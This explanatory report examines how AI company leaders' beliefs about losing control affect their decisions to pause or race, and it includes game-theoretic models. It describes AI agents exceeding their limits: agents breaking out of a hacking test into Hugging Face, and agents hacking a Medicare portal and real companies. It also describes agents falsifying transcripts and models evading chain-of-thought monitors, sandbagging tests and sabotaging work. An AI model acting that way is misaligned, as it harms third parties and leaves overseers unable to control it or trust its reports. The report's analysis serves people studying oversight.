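# How AI company leaders' beliefs about losing control shape their decisions in competitive races

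## What AI company leaders decide, and what losing control means

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their leaders decide when to train a new system, whether to use it internally, and when to release it to the public. Some of them say people could lose control of these systems. It is hard to tell whether that belief changes what a leader does, because a leader who stops may let someone less worried take the lead.

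Companies train these systems, called models, in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from a very large body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the company gives the model tasks and rewards it for doing them well. Companies increasingly run the finished models as agents, which take many steps on their own with tools such as a browser or a code terminal. The incidents that alarmed the industry in 2026 involved agents.

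### The companies and the people who run them

A frontier company is one whose models are among the most capable in the world. In December 2026, the American ones include OpenAI, with Sam Altman as chief executive, and Anthropic, with Dario Amodei. At Google, three people share the leadership. Sundar Pichai is the company's chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu has headed its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, since August. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory and used to run it, is now its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, where Alexandr Wang leads the Meta Superintelligence Labs division (Mint, *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model*, 2026). Elon Musk has merged his company xAI into SpaceX. In October he renamed the unit SpaceXSI, after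 President Donald Trump called for people to say "super intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). Michael Nicolls is the unit's president.

These companies are close together. Amodei estimates that only a few months often separate the leading American companies and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Amodei gave his estimate while arguing that such a delay at Anthropic was a real sacrifice, so short gaps suited his case. But Google's year also suggests that the gaps are short. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory; by November Google was back at the top of the rankings, according to Morris in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*,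 an interview with Kavukcuoglu published in Arabic. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead over China in computing power but describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

### Losing control

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. It differs from misuse, where the system obeys and the danger comes from the person giving the orders, and from misalignment, where the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Engineers may still be able to switch off a misaligned system easily. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

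People use "losing control" for events of very different sizes. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says that OpenAI "effectively lost control" of its technology in July 2026, when a group of its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That loss covered one group of agents, and OpenAI continued to train, pause and release models. Martin also describes a much larger loss, claiming that once models are more capable than their designers, the designers have by definition lost the ability to impose their will. But greater capability does not by definition end control, since programmers can still turn off a chess program that beats them. It is an open question whether people could do the same with a system that was also better than them at hacking and persuasion.

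People can correct a model's faults only if they notice them, so control depends heavily on monitorability, which is how well people can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. Altman and Brockman say that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Joe Benton, a researcher who recently left Anthropic, told reporters that there is no way to oversee models at the scale companies now train them.

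When a leader says "we may lose control", the words can express any of three beliefs, and they rest on different evidence.

Losing control can mean that a current model misbehaves, which can be established from records of past incidents, without a forecast. OpenAI had one such incident, the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside companies' systems without permission, according to Business Standard.

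Another belief is that the next model may be uncontrollable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reaches this view by imagining agents as misaligned as the July agents but more capable. He fears that in six to twelve months, a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This argument holds only if capabilities grow that fast and alignment does not catch up in the meantime. A leader who accepts everything in the July record but doubts either condition could see no reason to delay the next model.

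The broadest belief is that AI may escape control however carefully people build it. Altman and Brockman come close to this belief in their remark about perfectly aligned systems, but they apply it only to machines far beyond human understanding, and they ask for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. In the accompanying post, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman treats this as a later problem and says that monitorability and alignment are the limits on progress for now. Amodei does not share the broad belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that people can build AI safely, that the risk depends on developers' choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. Altman and Amodei, the two chief executives who argued most publicly for a slower pace in 2026, therefore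 fear somewhat different things.

News reports often blur these beliefs. In its account of the September alarm, Cyprus Mail reported that OpenAI had admitted it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems. But the article quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, more mildly, as saying that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, which is a statement about monitorability. The difference matters because these beliefs call for different actions. A fault in the present model calls for repairing it or limiting its use more tightly, fear of the next model calls for delaying its development, and doubt about the whole technology calls for setting a ceiling on it or not building it at all.

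### The decisions, and who takes them

Companies rarely say in public who gave a particular order. Altman and Brockman, describing a pause in September, write only that "we" paused. Who can take a decision depends largely on who controls the computers, the staff and the launch date. The decisions come up in roughly this order:

1. Start training. Pre-training a frontier model ties up a great deal of computing power, so this is a matter for the chief executive and the heads of research. At Google it also depends on what Alphabet will spend. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would move its next pre-training run from that month to January.

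2. Continue training. The staff who run the training are best placed to notice odd behaviour and can raise the alarm, but stopping for weeks needs the top of the company. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI some of its training for two.

3. Use the model internally. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without releasing it. Research and security chiefs can decide which colleagues get access and for what.

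4. Release it. The chief executive has the last word on the launch, with customers and investors waiting. OpenAI launched its Astra model in September at the same press conference at which Pachocki gave his warning.

5. Restrict it. A company can offer a model only to selected customers or switch off its most dangerous abilities. Governments can force this too: Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials judged its capabilities.

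6. Withdraw it. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to the same report. The company carried out the suspension, but the reason came from Washington.

7. Ask for outside limits. A chief executive can do this with an essay or in a conversation at the White House. Employees can do it without their employer, by petition.

A halt stops work already under way, a delay postpones the start of work, and a restriction limits who may use the result. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they require at each level of AI capability. These frameworks give leaders a standard for their decisions before a launch date is close.

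The order of these decisions matters because a late decision cannot make up for an early one. Refusing to release a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but does little against a model that escapes during training or testing. The Hugging Face agents were in an internal test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

Internal deployment deserves more attention than it gets because it is where recursive self-improvement would begin, with AI systems building more capable successors that then build the next ones. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei says AI systems cannot yet produce successive generations without people but may be able to soon. Anthropic therefore plans to try waiting 14 days after training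 each model that advances the frontier before letting it help with research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days.

### Why it is a race

Nobody has agreed on where this race ends. Kavukcuoglu's goal is to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can match people at most intellectual work. In Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, he calls being at the frontier "priority zero". He also says Google will keep human oversight of self-improving AI because he worries about losing control. He evidently sees no contradiction between trying to be first and keeping that oversight.

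Being ahead brings a company customers, capital and researchers. It also supports its share price, and in the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion. Amodei also wants Anthropic's safety practices to spread to its rivals, partly by winning recruits who tell other companies why they turned them down. He thinks this "race to the top" works better if Anthropic is ahead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

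Companies that fall behind lose standing and staff. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis gave up the top job in a restructuring that followed delayed models and a string of departures. *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (IBTimes UK, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Musk renamed his engineers' chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete". But falling behind does not always ruin a company. SpaceX rents computing power to the companies that are beating it, reportedly for about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic alone, and its AI division reportedly brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Rivals also buy models from one another. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in December to keep supplying Grok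 Build, a coding tool that SpaceX owns.

Martin and Axios both describe the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather both slow down than both race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. The description fits only if leaders gain by racing when a rival has slowed, and a leader who thinks the next model could kill everyone may not expect to gain.

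The other half of the problem is that a company keeps the gain from releasing a model early, while others bear most of the harm if it causes an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion expects to gain $50 billion from an early release that carries a 1% chance of an accident costing the world $20 trillion. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and releasing early looks worthwhile to it. But the expected loss to the world is $200 billion.

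Zuckerberg disagrees that this calls for coordination. He argues that each company should set its own pace because "labs face significant liability if their models cause harm". Liability could help somewhat with damage on the scale that Amodei fears from a botnet, hundreds of billions of dollars, because these companies hope to be worth more than that. Courts would still have to be able to establish who was at fault. But liability is inadequate when the damage exceeds what a company owns, and useless if everyone dies. The leaders would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, though their lives are a tiny part of the loss.

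Outsiders also share in the benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a delay would also lead to deaths. Slowing down would also hurt people who don't own AI companies, because roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios. Leaders and officials in the United States fear that a country that slows down alone will fall behind China in AI. The mismatch between private gain and shared harm remains, but the fastest pace is not necessarily the wrong one for everyone else.

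### The turn of 2026

Amodei thought that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. In June 2026 his *Policy on the AI Exponential* still compared political institutions to a tree that needs a day to say hello, while Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. After the Hugging Face incident in July, Altman said that the industry might have to pace development, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow it. On September 8 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, in an essay, Amodei asked for pacing, which means slowing but not stopping the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators,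 outside assessors with nearly the access of an employee. This was unilateral action, meaning that Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to agree. Altman promised to do the same, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Zuckerberg wanted no industry-wide coordination, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the idea of a pause. By November 30 Amodei was outlining a law to limit the industry's pace, and Altman and Brockman were writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

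## How leaders come to believe that a system is escaping control

Chief executives rarely see their own models misbehave. A monitoring tool or a member of staff notices odd behaviour in a test, somebody decides whether to report it, and some version of it reaches the people who can stop the work. Evidence can get lost at any step. Staff may not be looking, may think the behaviour minor, or may report it under a label that sends it to the wrong people. The best-documented example comes from OpenAI, which published a timeline of what its staff knew in the summer of 2026.

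### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test it used, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

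Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8 one of them began leaving messages where other agents could find them, and within hours dozens of agents were swapping discoveries and dividing up work. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on its servers and took passwords and some private data.

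The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway, while others called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part.

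METR's researchers had to leave much of the reading in their investigation to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says its text notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR's count of the agents is independent evidence, but the investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

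### When OpenAI knew

The behaviour began two months before the attack. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it, and others soon did the same. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the board |
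| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual activity; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | Staff closed the hole, told the vendor and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged odd use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the test runs |
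| July 20 | Passwords in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had reported stolen | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

Two groups of staff had seen a message board before July 5, but the leaders in charge that day did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security flaw, closing the hole and restarting the tests. That would have been reasonable for an ordinary flaw in a vendor's software, but here it drew attention away from the agents that had gone looking for the hole. The agents found another way out a day after the tests resumed.

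Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was safe. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, the company learned of its role in the break-in only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

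OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post from the same day says they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

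OpenAI's public description of the event also changed. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". By August 26, it was calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

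Some of the people closest to the damage were calmer. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. He may well be right, but the worry about control does not depend on malice, because an agent that will break into another company to pass a test is hard to direct whatever it intends.

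### The Medicare and Anthropic incidents

In June, before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It did so after it could not get non-public data from a different health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages that the Australian government released in November.

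OpenAI did not know about this for almost two months. After the Hugging Face incident, its security team reviewed billions of agent runs, and it had recorded this case by August 12. OpenAI did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address where the public reports security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability". Staff at the agency saw it a day later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after it was sent. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

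The damage was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records, and Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". But the case is in one way more worrying evidence about control than Hugging Face. The Medicare agent started hacking on its own during an ordinary research task, whereas the July agents were taking a hacking test and arguably just went too far in doing what OpenAI had asked.

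Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and within a day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. It could at first reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In each case someone had left internet access open by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that it had none, so Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model.

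This is a fair description of how Claude reached the internet, since it used an open path and did not have to break out, but it is a less convincing description of what Claude did next. In all four runs against one company, an older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised that the target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. Only the newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic finds that somewhat encouraging but warns against concluding much from three isolated cases.

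Other people can interpret the same kind of behaviour differently. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that a model under heavy pressure to reach hard goals can learn to bend its apparently good principles to fit them. He thinks recent incidents with "a non-OpenAI model" were probably an example. If he meant Claude, he was attributing to misalignment behaviour that Anthropic had mostly blamed on a faulty set-up. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder explanation, as its competitor OpenAI does in the harsher one.

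The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks and Anthropic's earliest incident for about three months, until the Hugging Face attack prompted both companies to search their records. So the run of incidents that leaders learned about that summer partly reflects when the companies started looking. A company that has not searched its records will have fewer incidents to report, and its chief executive will have less reason to worry.

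### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September gave leaders at OpenAI and other AI companies a different reason for concern, because the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Today's most capable models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and companies use other software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Astra includes less information that would reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought than Sol did, and has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in its documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

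OpenAI tested this partly by telling Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes get past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings rest largely on tests in which the company had asked for the evasion. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in innocent-looking text. It also says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, having drawn about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

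That last result is encouraging only if the flags are about as reliable for Astra as they were for Sol. A model can draw fewer flags because it behaves better or because it reveals less to the monitor. Monitors can also check a model's actions, so they can still catch some misbehavior when its reasoning reveals less, but OpenAI cannot tell from the count alone how much of the improvement is real.

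An incident gives leaders grounds for believing that a system is escaping control because it shows that a model has done something wrong. A loss of monitorability doesn't show that, but it makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company puts the chance that its new model has a serious hidden fault at 10%. If monitoring would catch such a fault 90% of the time and never raises false alarms, a clean record cuts the chance to about 1%. If monitoring would catch it only half the time, the same record leaves the chance at about 5%.

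After an incident, a leader can order people to fix what failed. But if the system has become harder to monitor, the leader may be unable to tell whether those fixes worked. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says it is unclear how much longer the current monitoring method will last, and that it will very likely stop doing its present job within a year.

People can also exaggerate this kind of evidence. Before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model did part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which alarmed safety researchers. Pachocki and several colleagues said the report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited how far it used the technique, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders could not easily check either account. Yet Pachocki was about to publish a much gloomier view of monitoring in general.

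### Why Amodei, Pachocki and Altman grew more worried

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, the basis of his botnet forecast. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, though he thought it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and it happened at one company.

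He is well placed to judge the first reason because he can see how much of Anthropic's research Claude does. For the second, he relied on what OpenAI and METR had published, and his summary is starker than their accounts. He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that made sacrifices for the group. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, but OpenAI also found agents that walked away, ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way. A warning can be weakened before it reaches an executive, as happened at OpenAI in June, or it can lose its caveats.

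Amodei's change of mind is partly about what a slowdown would achieve. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models, which could not yet act coherently as agents, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who agrees with him about the danger could still oppose a slowdown if they doubted that researchers would learn enough in that time.

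Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, had long been uneasy. He recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. By September 2026, he had become less confident in chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main way of checking on such machines. The company had avoided training the reasoning itself so that models would have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki gives three reasons why this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing any reasoning down.

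He thinks these problems may be solvable, but he concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His case rests on a trend in the models and on his expectation, based on internal results, that progress will continue into recursive self-improvement, so it does not depend on the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders have not seen those results, but his warning deserves some weight because he is in charge of the research and would have had good commercial reasons to keep it to himself.

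Altman's public position changed over the same months. He commented on pacing after the July incident, and in November he and Brockman warned about monitorability. Pachocki had made that argument in September, which suggests that the belief spread from the research staff to the leadership, although Altman may have reached it by himself.

Staff can also be more pessimistic than their chief executives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him saying this in support of a colleague who had just resigned. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei is more optimistic about building AI safely, though he hears from people like Hubinger.

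### Leaders who do not share the alarm

Zuckerberg's argument from liability is about who should set the pace, so he could accept everything METR found and still make it. Huang dismissed the idea of a pause, but he does not seem to think that AI is weak either. Axios counts him among the industry leaders who spoke in September about the arrival of AGI. So their disagreement with Amodei is not simply about how capable the models are.

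There is a reasonable case for staying calm, much of it from the companies that raised the alarm. The agents in OpenAI's July hacking test lacked the standard ChatGPT set-up and instructions. When OpenAI later repeated the test with both in place, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Anthropic says that its usual safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. On this view, careless testing caused the summer's incidents, and companies can fix it without slowing down.

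The calm view is more convincing for the models of July 2026 than for their successors, where Amodei and Pachocki place most of the danger. Companies have to test models with some safeguards off to learn what they can do. Each new model will go through this testing with greater abilities than the last, and the test environment will have to contain it.

Pachocki says the strongest argument he sees for speed is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. He accepts this need but does not want it to become "an excuse for recklessness". A leader who worries more about a rival's models than about his own could give the argument more weight than Pachocki does.

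### What research on managers adds

In their classic 1987 paper, *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, James March and Zur Shapira drew on interviews and surveys with several hundred executives and found that managers treat risk as something they can control. Managers distinguished taking risks from gambling because they believed a good manager uses skill and information to improve the odds instead of accepting them. They paid more attention to how bad an outcome could be than to how likely it was, and tended to ignore possibilities they thought very improbable.

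Some of this is recognisable in the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered their incidents with long lists of repairs, and Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that better monitoring and controls could overcome this type of risk. When Amodei warned about a botnet, he gave a date and an estimate of the damage, but no probability. Even in his plan for pacing, he assumes that careful developers can bring the risk down. That confidence may be justified. March and Shapira described how managers think about control, so we can't use their findings to judge how much control AI companies have.

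Later research partly supports this account. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked American finance chiefs for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. This shows that senior executives can be far too sure of their forecasts, but not that they overestimate their control, since finance chiefs don't control the stock market.

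Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people who learn of a near miss often treat it as a success because nothing bad happened, and go on to take more risk. OpenAI's staff did something similar in early July 2026, when they contained one breach and restarted the tests. Amodei was arguing against this reaction when he warned that the Hugging Face incident was easy to dismiss.

None of these studies covers AI executives, and the findings may not apply to them. Unlike most managers, the heads of AI companies have talked for years about their products causing a catastrophe, so they may be less inclined to ignore unlikely disasters. They also get less feedback. A manager who overestimates his control over an ordinary business will usually lose some money and can learn from it, but nobody has yet had the chance to learn from a serious loss of control over AI.

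## When belief in danger leads to stopping and when it leads to racing

Two chief executives can agree about how dangerous the next AI system is and still make opposite decisions, because each must also guess what rivals would do if he stopped. Economists and political scientists have built many models of this choice, but they disagree about whether fear slows a race.

### A small model of the choice

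This example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the head of the leading company must decide whether to build the next system. He values the possible outcomes as follows:

- His company builds the system and keeps control of it: 1
- A rival builds it and keeps control of it: v = 0.5
- Everyone waits: w = 0.9
- Somebody's system causes a disaster: −L = −10

He thinks his own system would cause a disaster with probability p. If he stops, a rival goes on with probability q, and the rival's system then causes a disaster with probability r, which he puts at 20%. Going on is worth

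(1 − p) − pL = 1 − 11p

and stopping is worth

S = q[(1 − r)v − rL] + (1 − q)w = 0.9 − 2.5q.

He does better by stopping when p is greater than (1 − S)/(1 + L).

| Chance that a rival goes on (q) | Value of stopping (S) | He stops if his own danger (p) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 50% | −0.35 | 12.3% |
| 100% | −1.6 | 23.6% |

A leader who puts the danger of his own system at 10% will stop if he thinks a rival is less than 40% likely to continue, and will continue if he thinks the likelihood is higher. News about a rival can therefore change his decision without changing his view of the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials who find falling behind unacceptable might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

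Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher. But a leader decides about one model at a time, and he might think each model is much less dangerous than AI as a whole.

If the leader in the example puts the risk between 0.9% and 23.6%, he wants to do whatever his rival does. If the rival has the same preference, game theorists call the situation a stag hunt. Each would stop if sure the other would too, but without that assurance both keep racing. The prisoner's dilemma applies only below 0.9%.

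The LessWrong post reaches the same conclusion with a simpler model, which assigns a value of zero to a world where nobody builds the system. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster reaches 10%. In a stag hunt, an agreement to stop doesn't strictly need penalties, because nobody gains by breaking it while the others keep it. The hard part is for the participants to prove to each other that they are keeping it. *The Selfish Moratorium* makes the related argument that racing is not always a country's best strategy and that a moratorium can be in its own interest.

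### What the assumptions mean in practice

When a rival is sure to go on, the leader's decision depends heavily on how dangerous he thinks the rival is. If he puts r at 5% instead of 20%, he stops once his own danger passes 9.3%. If he puts it at 40%, he keeps going until his own danger passes 42.7%. In practice, a leader who puts r high believes that "we are more careful than they are". Every leader in the race can hold this convenient belief, but they can't all be right.

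The value of a rival's win, v, depends on who the rival is. A leader might put v close to 1 for a company with similar values and below zero for a government he fears. If he puts v at −1 and is sure the rival will continue, he will continue too, accepting a danger of up to 34.5%.

A w of 0.9 means he expects to get most of the benefits later if everyone waits. Someone whose company could not survive a long pause, or who thinks of patients who would die waiting for new medicines, would set w lower. With w at 0.3, he stops only above 6.4%, even if he is certain that everyone else will stop with him.

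Believing that a disaster would be worse has little effect on a leader who expects his rivals to go on. If he comes to think it would be ten times worse, so that L is 100, his threshold falls from 0.9% to 0.1% when he is sure his rivals will stop, but only from 23.6% to 20.4% when he is sure they will go on, because he fears the same disaster from their systems as from his own. When L is very large, he is in effect comparing the chance that his own system causes the disaster with the chance that a rival goes on and causes it. Persuading leaders that AI could kill everyone, and not just bankrupt a company, may therefore change little unless they also come to expect restraint from their rivals.

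### When everyone's system is equally dangerous

In the example, the leader's system and the rival's carry different dangers. But if nobody knows how to control such a system, the danger may be the same whoever builds it. Suppose that r equals p, that a rival is certain to go on if the leader stops, and that only one system ever gets built. Going on is worth (1 − p) − 10p and stopping is worth 0.5(1 − p) − 10p. The disaster term, −10p, cancels out, so going on is better by 0.5(1 − p), and the leader would go on whenever p is below 1.

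Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar result from a more elaborate model of two competitors deciding when to deploy AGI. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts both equally, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect when they deploy. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and predicts that smaller disasters, or warning shots, will not slow the race.

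This conclusion depends heavily on the rival being certain to continue. If the leader in the example sees a 10% chance that the rival would stop too, he stops once the shared danger passes about 30%. If he sees a 50% chance, he stops once it passes about 5%. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which each side takes it for granted that the other will accelerate. He contrasts this with RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the choice before the race begins. In Tan's summary of that model, both sides can settle on restraint once the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

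The events of 2026 don't fit Tan's prediction very well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the Hugging Face incident. But neither stopped permanently, so the prediction may still hold for the race as a whole.

### When the dangers add up

It is also possible that several companies build such systems, and that any one of them can cause the disaster. The leader then can't prevent his rival's gamble by going first. He only adds his own to it. Suppose the rival is certain to go on, the two systems fail independently, and a win that the two companies share is worth u = 0.75 to the leader. Going on is worth (1 − p)(1 − r)u minus L times the chance that at least one system fails. Stopping is still worth (1 − r)v − rL. The leader stops when p is greater than

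(u − v)/(u + L) = 0.25/10.75 = 2.3%.

The rival's danger, r, has dropped out of the formula, so believing that his rival is reckless gives the leader no reason to go on. A leader who puts both his own danger and his rival's at 10% would go on in the original example but stop here.

So the choice between stopping and racing depends heavily on whether building the first superintelligence would protect people from later systems. The LessWrong post assumes it would, because the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. But if the loser's misaligned system could also cause a catastrophe, each side may prefer to stop regardless of what the other does, according to a discussion below the post.

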